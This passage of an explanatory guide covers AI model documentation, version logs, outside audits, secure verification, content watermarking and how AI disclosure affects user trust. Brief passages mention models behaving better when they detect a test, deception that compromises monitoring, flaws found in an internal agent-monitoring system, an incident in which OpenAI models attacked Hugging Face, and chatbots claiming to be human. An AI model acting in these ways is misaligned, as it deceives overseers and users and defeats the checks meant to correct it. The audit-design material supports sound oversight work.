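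The card is much less informative about how Anthropic made the model. *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of weights, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed. The card describes the data only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Companies can still learn a lot from the test results when choosing a model, but the card doesn't give researchers enough information to connect the model's behaviour with its training.

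A card this long can also bury its most important points. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was written by a regular reviewer of system cards, who admits to skipping parts of this one. Most customers will read much less. Anthropic's two-page summary at the front helps, and it includes the problem with conversations about self-harm. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI numbered its main findings, including the drop in monitorability, and published a shorter overview.

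The language-model company can test its summary by giving 20 of its customers' engineers ten minutes with the card and asking them to name Acorn's three main limits. If fewer than 18 name all three, the company should rewrite the summary.

### Keeping the documentation up to date

A card can also fall out of date after release. For 19 months, DeepSeek's customers could use the name "deepseek-chat", which referred to a series of different models over ten documented releases. A firm that had read the documentation only at the start would soon have been relying on facts about a model it no longer used.

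The law leaves developers some discretion about when to update. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide what counts. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers. The thresholds here are illustrative:

| Trigger | Example for Acorn | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities or refusals change substantially | New weights raise its score on network attacks by 10 points | Repeat all safety tests and publish a new version of the card |
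| Behaviour drifts under the same version name | Refusals on 1,000 fixed prompts rise from 5% to 8% | Find the cause and update the affected fields |
| The company changes another part of the product | New instructions, filter, search tool or limit on computing power | Add a dated entry to the public log within five days |

A threshold should be larger than the changes chance usually produces. If Acorn normally refuses 5% of the prompts, the refusal rates in two sets of 1,000 answers would rarely differ by more than 2 percentage points by chance, so a rise of 3 points is worth investigating.

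The third trigger is easy to overlook because the weights stay the same. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. One person scored the companies and a second checked the evidence, so individual scores may be inaccurate.

A version log should give the date of each change, what the company changed and why. Anthropic's card starts with one. The corrections include figures that the company had mislabelled as showing Mythos instead of Fable, and a description of a grading change that wasn't yet in place when it ran the test. Sixteen days after publication, the company also corrected its rating of alignment risk (the risk from the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) in the summary from "low" to "very low". In April, the day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic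 removed a quotation that had come from another model. Publishing such corrections is good practice because readers who relied on the first version can see what was wrong. Companies that follow the EU's code also keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model's release.

Software could prevent many of these mistakes by copying facts directly from the records of training and testing. If each score is stored with its model version and grading code, nobody has to remember which model a figure belongs to. But a person still has to write the parts that require judgement, or the company will end up with the kind of card that half of the fine-tuned models have, with every training setting and no useful account of the limits. Each field also needs one named owner:

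| Field | Source | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights, training operations, dates | Training log, copied automatically | Head of training |
| Types and amounts of data | Batch records, copied automatically | Head of data |
| Test scores, with version, settings and interval | Stored test runs, copied automatically | Head of testing |
| Intended and unsupported uses | Product manager's text, reviewed every quarter | Product manager |
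| Known limits and advice | Safety lead's text, based on tests and customers' reports | Safety lead |

The company can also set its release software to stop a launch if the card has an empty field or lists a version other than the one being launched. Outsiders would still need an audit to confirm that the company is running the model it tested.

A card that covers a family of models should give a separate result for each one, as Anthropic did when it stated whether it had tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Suppose the company also sells Acorn Mini, a smaller and cheaper version, and reports only that "Acorn models" pass 78% of customer-service tasks. A shop that buys Mini might get a model that passes 55%. If the company hasn't tested Mini, it should write "not tested" so that readers don't assume the larger model's score applies.

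## Preparing for outside audit

A shop that reads Acorn's card has only the company's word that the model invented a refund rule in 23 of 1,000 test conversations. An outside auditor can check this figure by reading the 23 conversations, looking for others that the company scored too generously, and repeating the test with new questions.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) why publishing more information wouldn't achieve the same thing as an outside audit. Companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential, and interpreting those details often takes an expert. An auditor can examine confidential material and publish a conclusion that everyone else can use.

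### Outcomes, model and process

Auditors can examine what happened to people, how the model behaves, or how the organisation works. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 55% from another. An outcome audit compares the lender's real decisions across groups, so it could find this gap but not its cause. A model audit runs the model on test applications, and might find that the model treats similar applicants from both groups alike. A process audit uses interviews and internal records, and might find that loan officers override the model more often for one group and that nobody reviews the overrides. If the lender commissioned only the model audit, the report would show no problem, because that audit doesn't cover what loan officers do with the model's output.

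Auditors use different names for their services. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) uses "assurance" for a review of both process and outcomes, and "audit" only for a check of outcomes, usually after release. A developer should ask what an audit covers before paying for it.

### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor still can't establish |
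|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs on the kinds of input tested | That a failure never occurs, or why it occurs |
| Some internal outputs, such as probabilities and written reasoning | Also how sure the model was, and whether its reasoning mentions a shortcut | Which abilities further training would bring out |
| Weights, with permission to train the model further | Also whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it | Which data or decision caused a problem |
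| Training data, code and internal records | Where a problem came from, and what the developer knew about it | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone aren't enough. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but they can't rule one out because nobody can try every possible input. If an auditor sends Acorn 10,000 questions and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate for such questions could still be about 0.03%, which would mean 300 dangerous answers a day if Acorn gets a million similar questions daily. The real number could be higher, because customers ask things the auditor didn't think of.

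An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot could only collect conversations in which it didn't seem to adapt. If the auditor analysed the model's activations and couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt, because a model can't adapt to information it doesn't represent. Methods for reading activations are still unreliable, so permission to train the model further is probably more useful to auditors at present.

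Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying on the draft AI Act. It wrote that "there will always be better methods" of verifying performance, such as checking inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Google is right about common errors. An auditor who wants to know how often the lender's model misjudges customers should run the model rather than read its code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that query results reliably reflect how a system would behave in practice, and that query access carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and does not specify when auditors need more. They need more when a developer claims that a failure is extremely rare or that a dangerous ability is absent.

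### Keeping the model secure

Developers worry that auditors will leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors send their analysis code to the developer's servers, which would return only the results. The auditors could first develop the code on a mock model. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

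Even with these measures, some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to challenge individual requests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that auditors who work on site may come across secrets unrelated to the audit. It suggests supervising auditors, keeping them away from other projects, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

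### What to build before the auditor arrives

| Preparation | When to start | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen versions of the model, with its instructions, filters and settings | At each release | The auditor tests a different product from the one customers used |
| Event logs | Before the first real decision | Nobody can reconstruct what the model did |
| A reproducible test environment, with the same software, tools and test data | During the company's own testing | Results differ between runs and nobody knows why |
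| Random samples of data from before and after each filter | During data collection | The auditor can't check what the filters removed |
| A secure room or interface | Several months before the audit | The auditor spends the first weeks waiting for access |
| A contract covering access and publication | Before sharing anything confidential | The company can bury a bad result |

Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have faced models that changed during a test, very low query limits, and software bugs that appeared only after hours of testing. The language-model company can find such problems before an audit by giving an engineer from another team a week to repeat one published test with only the access an auditor would have.

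Even invited investigators may lack something essential. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating its models' attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

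Process audits depend on people's memories unless someone wrote things down at the time. Kim and colleagues reviewed a system for allocating housing assistance that three successive teams had worked on. One person they interviewed found it hard to answer questions about work done long before.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. These duties begin in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The lender already plans to store the details of each decision for three years. It should also log the time of each decision, any change to the cut-off, and who made the change.

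An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. The lender can give each entry a hash, calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

H is the formula that produces the hash. If someone alters an entry from March, its hash and every later one will change. The lender can send the latest hash to the auditor each week, which reveals nothing about applicants. The auditor can later recalculate the whole chain and compare its hashes with the ones the lender sent. This method can't detect a decision that the lender never logged, so the auditor should also compare the number of logged refusals with the number of refusal letters.

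The contract with the auditor determines whether anyone else outside the company will learn the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations, calls for auditors to have full editorial control and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. It would let companies redact reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

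The language-model company could write these terms into its contract:

- The auditor receives the same payment whatever the findings.
- The company has 30 days to correct factual errors and request redactions, after which the auditor publishes.
- The report lists every request for access that the company refused.

The customer-service firm also needs an agreement with the supplier of its base model. Without one, its auditor can examine the fine-tuning but will have nobody to ask about the original training.

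### The AI Office and embedded evaluators

Some outside examination is compulsory. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluations of general-purpose models. The Office can also appoint independent experts and request access to the models, including their source code, through an interface or other technical means.

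The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR, but a provider can be fined just for failing to give required access to its model. The language-model company should therefore have a secure interface ready even if it doesn't plan to hire an auditor.

The company might sign the EU's code for Acorn. Providers of models with systemic risk that sign it also need qualified independent evaluators, unless they can't find any. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. A developer can ask a prospective auditor how it would score under that system.

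The Office is also studying embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. METR carried out the first such assessment of a leading developer's internal systems in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

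Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The AI Office hasn't settled the details and will hold a workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists open questions, such as how much access evaluators should have, what they may publish and who should grade them.

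Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the work around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. The language-model company can prepare for any kind of audit by listing its claims with the access needed to check each one:

| Claim | Access needed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "Acorn invented a refund rule in 23 of 1,000 conversations." | Queries | Run 1,000 new conversations on the frozen version |
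| "Acorn can't break into our test network, even without its safeguards." | Weights, or a version without safeguards | Train the model further on similar tasks, then repeat the test |
| "The graders never saw the written reasoning." | Training code and logs | Read what the graders received in 300 randomly chosen cases |
| "We removed 31,000 domains that opted out." | Searches of the training text | Look up 300 of the domains, chosen at random |

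If none of the 300 domains appears in the training text, up to about 1% of the 31,000 could still be in it. The auditor should report this as "no more than about 310 domains", which is more accurate than "none".

### The lender's audit

The lender's auditor has to decide how many decisions to examine. To detect a difference between approval rates of 60% and 55%, the auditor can use this formula:

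n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of applicants needed from each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' approval rates. A z₁ of 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and a z₂ of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

With only 200 applicants from each group, the auditor would have a 17% chance of detecting the true 5-point gap. Even if the sample showed exactly that gap, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +15 points. The lender might take "no statistically significant difference" to mean there is no gap, even though an audit of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. The audit report should therefore state the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected.

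A small sample can also lead an auditor to overstate a gap. With 200 per group, the observed gap has to be nearly 10 points to be statistically significant, so an auditor who did detect the 5-point gap would report it as about twice its true size or more.

For a small group, the auditor may need several years of records. Suppose the lender gets 10,000 applications a year, 5% of them from a group with a 55% approval rate, and approves 60% of everyone else. The auditor can compare the group with all other applicants:

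| Logs kept for | Applicants from the smaller group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 250 | 34% |
| 1 year | 500 | 59% |
| 3 years | 1,500 | 97% |

The AI Act's six-month minimum is therefore too short for this audit. But three years of records may cover several versions of the model, so the auditor should also check whether the gap appeared or disappeared when the lender changed versions.

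The auditor should write down which groups to compare before looking at the data. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if the lender treats everyone equally. A real gap could also come from differences in the groups' debts or payment records, so it doesn't prove unfair treatment. The auditor should then compare applicants with similar finances and look at the officers' overrides.

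### How far an audit can be trusted

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for the most advanced AI companies, so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal outputs and a few documents | Undisclosed models; staff who don't follow written policy | $300,000–600,000 |
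| 2: moderate | Months | Also more internals, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All weights, training data, records and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

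In a January 2026 paper, Miles Brundage and his coauthors recommend level 1 audits for advanced general-purpose AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible at the time, and they describe the costs as very uncertain. Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits.

Even so, cost is a weak objection for a large developer. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the computing power to train Acorn costs about $33 million. A level 1 audit would add less than 2% to that. At the same prices, the customer-service firm's fine-tuning uses about $800 of computing, so the firm could justify only a much smaller audit, perhaps one covering a few hundred conversations and the firm's handling of personal data.

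Kim and colleagues designed an audit process for more ordinary AI systems. The auditor interviews people in every role, from executives to those the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The auditor then uses a scoring guide to rate each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for process and outcome. The overall grade can be "inadequate access", so a company can't get a good grade by withholding evidence.

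They tried the process on the housing system and on a private company's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing 11 people in all. They found that the company had built the tool under pressure from executives to show it was doing something with AI. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the company later scrapped the tool. An audit at the planning stage might have saved the cost of building it.

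Six outside experts thought the process was generally usable, though one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it. Another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. The trial is weak evidence that the process works, because the researchers collected no data, test results or documentation from either system. They tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells audits.

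### Checking a model without seeing it

Technical verification could let an auditor confirm a result without seeing the weights. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the test questions, and neither can read the other's material. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program it ran.

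Running a model on secure hardware usually adds little overhead, because the chip calculates at about its normal speed and most of the extra work is encrypting data on its way in and out. Setting up a test is harder. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

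A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The company publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights, then supplies a proof that those weights produced a particular answer. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Suppose one chip needs 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Proving 1,000 test answers would then take about ten days. If the time rises in proportion to the number of weights, Acorn would need more than five months for its larger model. The company could divide the work among many chips or prove only a random sample of answers.

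Both methods establish only that a particular model gave particular answers. They can't establish that the questions were good or that customers receive the same model. To show the latter, the company would also have to run its public service in enclaves or prove to customers that some of its answers came from that model.

### Why a clean report may mean little

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company paying for the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but they found little evidence on how well these alternatives work. Until such an alternative is in place, an auditor can at least disclose what share of its income comes from the company it audits. In other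 industries, getting more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client raises doubts about an auditor's independence.

Evaluators can depend on a company even if they take no money from it, because they need its permission to test the next model. The AI Evaluator Forum tried to set minimum terms for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard can't stop companies from using future access as leverage, and that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These criticisms are fair, and the language-model company can respond in its contract by promising the auditor access to its next two models whatever the report finds, and by agreeing not to hire anyone from the audit team for a year.

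An accurate audit can still mislead readers who assume it covers more than the auditor tested. If an auditor tests a model called Acorn and finds no serious problems, the same may not be true of Acorn Mini, or of a more capable version that only the company's staff use. Like a model card, the audit report should name the exact versions and settings tested. It should also list what the auditor didn't examine and which changes, such as a new filter or search tool, would require a new audit.

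Companies can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it better in general. The auditor should keep some questions private, and the company should agree not to store them or train on them. Suppose Acorn passes 92% of 200 published questions but only 78% of 200 equally difficult private ones. The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21 points, which is good evidence that the published score is too high. Private questions won't help if the model behaves better than usual when it detects a test, so the auditor should also examine a sample of real conversations, with personal details removed.

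Auditors also have no agreed standard for what counts as safe enough. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators use different scoring rules and often don't state what would make a model fail. Martino Lena points out that even the AI Office has to work partly with definitions the companies wrote. Lena proposes a public list of the choices behind each safety claim, such as when the company decided to stop testing. The language-model company can record those choices and the pass marks before the audit begins. If it later lowers a pass mark from 95% to 90%, the auditor can report both numbers.

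## Informing users, and what it does to trust

Few of the people who chat with Acorn, or with the customer-service firm's chatbot, will open a system card or an audit report, so they have to learn about the AI inside the product, usually from a sentence or two. They need to know that they are dealing with AI, which content AI made, what they shouldn't use the system for, and what happens to the data they type in.

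### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to build this notice into the system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what satisfies this requirement, though they don't bind the courts. The notice has to appear by the start of the first conversation, in a place where people will see it, so the customer-service firm can't put it only in the terms of use. "Hi, I'm Mia, your shopping assistant" also fails, because human staff are called assistants too. "This system uses LLMs" fails because it names a technology without telling customers that no human is answering. "You are chatting with an AI system", at the top of the chat window, would pass.

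One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are easier to mislead or harm, including in health advice, financial advice and complaints handling. If a customer asks about a parcel and then makes a complaint, the firm's chatbot should repeat the notice. It must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused about whether it is.

The firm has to prepare for that last duty before it fine-tunes the model. In its old support conversations, some human staff will have told customers "I'm a real person", and a model trained on those lines may repeat them. The firm should remove them from the training data, then ask the finished model in 300 different ways whether it is human. If none of the answers is yes, the true failure rate for such questions is probably below 1%.

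Providers can leave out the notice if it is obvious that users are dealing with AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt, such as a coding tool sold only to professional developers. It doesn't cover a chatbot that children or elderly people might use. The firm also needs no notice for messages that AI drafts and an employee properly reviews and sends, but it does need one if staff only have the option to step in. AI agents that deal with other people, for example to make a booking, must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for.

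### Marking content that AI has made

In the EU, providers must put a mark in AI output that software can read, and offer a way to detect it. Deployers must add a label that people can see or hear, but only to deepfakes and to text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday meaning. If one of the shops uses AI to make a coat look better in an advertisement than in real life, the picture may count as a deepfake. A photo of a real car against an AI-generated background doesn't, as long as the advertisement isn't misleading about the car. Exceptions to the duty to mark output include source code, spelling corrections and translations.

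California's AI Transparency Act covers less content but requires more information in the mark. SB 1000 rewrote the Act on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so the Act now applies to any generator publicly accessible in the state. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

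| | EU, Article 50 | California, after SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Content to mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Information in the mark | That AI generated or altered the content | Provider, system and version, time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some published text | None required from providers |
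| Means of checking | Provider must make detection available | Free public tool, which a third party may supply |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies) | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

According to the bill's findings, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), conflicts between the visible and hidden information about a file damage trust. That is a reason to keep the two consistent, but a weak reason to drop the visible information, since most people will never upload a picture to a checking tool.

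SB 1000 also covers companies that license a generator. If a licensee changes the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours after learning of the change to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. According to TechInformed, large platforms and sites that host models for download get their own duties in January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices get theirs a year later.

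### How each mark works, and how it gets lost

Most providers will follow the EU's voluntary code on marking, which is separate from the code for general-purpose models. More than 180 organisations had signed the marking code by early August, and the Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, as Reed Smith reports. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks for two layers of marking in images, audio, video and documents, because no single technique is good enough.

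The first layer is metadata, a note stored in the file alongside the content. The provider signs it digitally so that anyone can check who wrote it and whether someone has changed it since. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks C2PA is the only existing standard that fits the code's description. Signed metadata can hold a lot of detail, but Mondaq notes that it can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads the file. Screenshots don't preserve it either.

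The second layer is a watermark, a pattern in the content itself that people can't perceive. For text, the best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, and makes green tokens a little more likely. Readers notice nothing, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green tokens:

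z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The higher z is, the less likely the pattern arose by chance. If γ is one half, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones. If the model uses 140, z is 5.7, which fewer than one in ten million human texts would reach.

The evidence is much weaker in short or edited text. If a reply has only 50 tokens and 35 are green, the proportion is the same but z falls to 2.8. It also falls to 2.8 if someone's edits destroy the pattern in half of the 200-token text. About one human text in 300 would score that high by chance, so a teacher who checked 3,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect about ten students.

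The code exempts very short text, requires a watermark in plain text of more than 200 tokens, and lets providers limit the text detector to experts such as researchers and fact-checkers. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the watermark is its only layer of marking. Many replies from the customer-service chatbot will be too short for a useful watermark, but customers have the notice at the top of the window.

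| Mark | Who can read it | How it gets lost | When to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Anyone | Cropping, short clips, copying the text without the label | Any time before publication |
| Signed metadata | Software that supports the standard | Screenshots, re-uploading, changes of format | When designing how the product saves files |
| Watermark | The matching detector | Paraphrasing, translation, heavy editing, very short text | When designing how the model generates output |

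Only someone who controls how the model picks its tokens can add this kind of watermark. The customer-service firm runs an open-weight model itself, so it can add one. A firm that buys access to a closed service usually depends on the supplier to do it. If the language-model company publishes Acorn's weights, anyone can run them without the watermarking step. To prevent that, the company would have to train the pattern into the weights before release, and further training might still remove it.

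The code requires marks to survive ordinary changes such as cropping, compression and paraphrasing as far as technically feasible. It also requires providers to test them against deliberate removal. Slaughter and May, a law firm, doubts that this is very reassuring once content spreads across many platforms. Detection is also awkward because each watermark needs its own detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. For now, failing to detect a mark is very little evidence that a person made the content.

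### Unsuitable uses and personal data

The survey of 400 people suggested that users care more about a system's limits when those limits affect what they are about to do. The customer-service chatbot could therefore save its warning about unsuitable uses until someone asks about ingredients, then say, "I can't tell you whether this is safe for your allergy. Please check the label or ask our staff." In the welcome message, the same warning would mostly annoy people with unrelated requests, such as returning a pair of shoes.

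The firm should write its data notice before the first conversation, because the notice limits what the firm can do with the data later. Under the GDPR, when the firm collects people's data, it has to tell them why it wants the data, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. If the firm promises not to train on conversations, it can't simply change its mind later when it needs more examples. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

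A short version can sit beside the box where customers type: "We keep this chat for 30 days and don't use it to train AI." It can link to the full policy. If the firm wants to train on the chats, it should say so in the same place and record each customer's choice with the conversation so that the data team can filter by it later.

### Trust and warranted trust

The code on marking calls transparency "fundamental to fostering trust", but the Commission's guidelines say chatbot notices are meant to prevent people from relying too much on AI and to let them calibrate their trust. A company that hopes its notices will make customers trust it more may be disappointed if the notices work as the guidelines intend.

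Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. It is warranted if it rises and falls with the system's reliability. A person trusts a chatbot too much if they follow every answer when it is right 60% of the time, and too little if they ignore it when it is right 99% of the time. A survey that measures only how much people trust AI can't show whether a rise or fall in trust is warranted.

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly. A large majority said they would trust a system more if it had safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks.

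That seems to support the claim that transparency builds trust, but people are not very good at predicting their own behaviour. In the same survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it. Many people evidently distrust AI in general but still accept its answers.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had produced pictures, videos and text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. These results are good evidence that people want labels, but they don't show how labels affect trust.

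### What happens when people disclose AI

Experiments can answer that question better, and most find that disclosure lowers trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 of them, with more than 5,000 participants, for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Trust fell by 16% among students when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm disclosed using AI in its advertising, and by 20% among clients when a graphic designer disclosed using AI. Rewording the disclosure didn't remove the effect. But staying silent is risky, because trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

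The effect on sales can be much larger. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as experienced staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, sales fell by almost 80%. Sales fell less when it disclosed later in the call, but Article 50 now rules that out in the EU. The effect is probably smaller now, because customers in the study with more experience of AI reacted less badly, and people today have talked to far more chatbots than customers had in 2019.

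Disclosure can also help. Nika Mozafari and colleagues found in *Trust me, I'm a bot* (2022) that disclosure reduced trust when customers had an important problem, but made them more likely to stay with the company when the chatbot failed to solve the problem. Customers may forgive a machine for a mistake they would resent from an employee. The customer-service firm's chatbot will sometimes fail, so the firm has a practical reason to be open from the start.

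### When explanations make people accept wrong advice

Telling people more about an AI's answer can make them trust it too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

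Seeing how a model works doesn't reliably help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded participants.

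In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on the incorrect ones when the answers came with sources. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) tested 404 people on medical questions. When the model used phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right.

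Sources probably help because people can check them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea by giving 731 people mazes for which an AI suggested the exit. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, but the explanation didn't help when checking it took as much work as solving the maze.

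On average, though, explanations seem to achieve little. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23), and explanations made no significant difference. This average includes good and bad explanations, so it doesn't contradict the maze result, but the firm can't assume an explanation will help without testing it.

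### Is lower trust a cost or a success?

Companies tend to see lower trust after disclosure as a drawback. The sales calls partly support this view, because the chatbot sold as well as experienced staff, but customers still thought a disclosed chatbot knew less. Disclosure can also put honest companies at a disadvantage when their competitors stay silent, though Article 50 reduces that problem by making everyone disclose.

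The other interpretation is that lower trust is a reasonable response to what people learn from disclosure. A student who learns that AI graded an essay may reasonably suspect that the professor spent less time on it. A customer who hangs up on a sales chatbot after learning what it is has made a choice that they couldn't have made without disclosure. Luo and colleagues measured the company's sales, not whether buyers were better off.

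Disclosing that AI was used can lower trust in good content as well as bad, so it doesn't necessarily help people judge quality. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested such labels with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

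People are entitled to know that they are dealing with AI, even if some of them then trust it less than they should. But they can't judge how reliable an answer is just from knowing that AI produced it. Saying on the label what the AI did would also correct some wrong assumptions, and the EU code encourages deployers to state whether AI generated the content or only modified it. To match their trust to the system's reliability, people also need to know where it fails or have an easy way to check its output.

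### Testing a notice before launch

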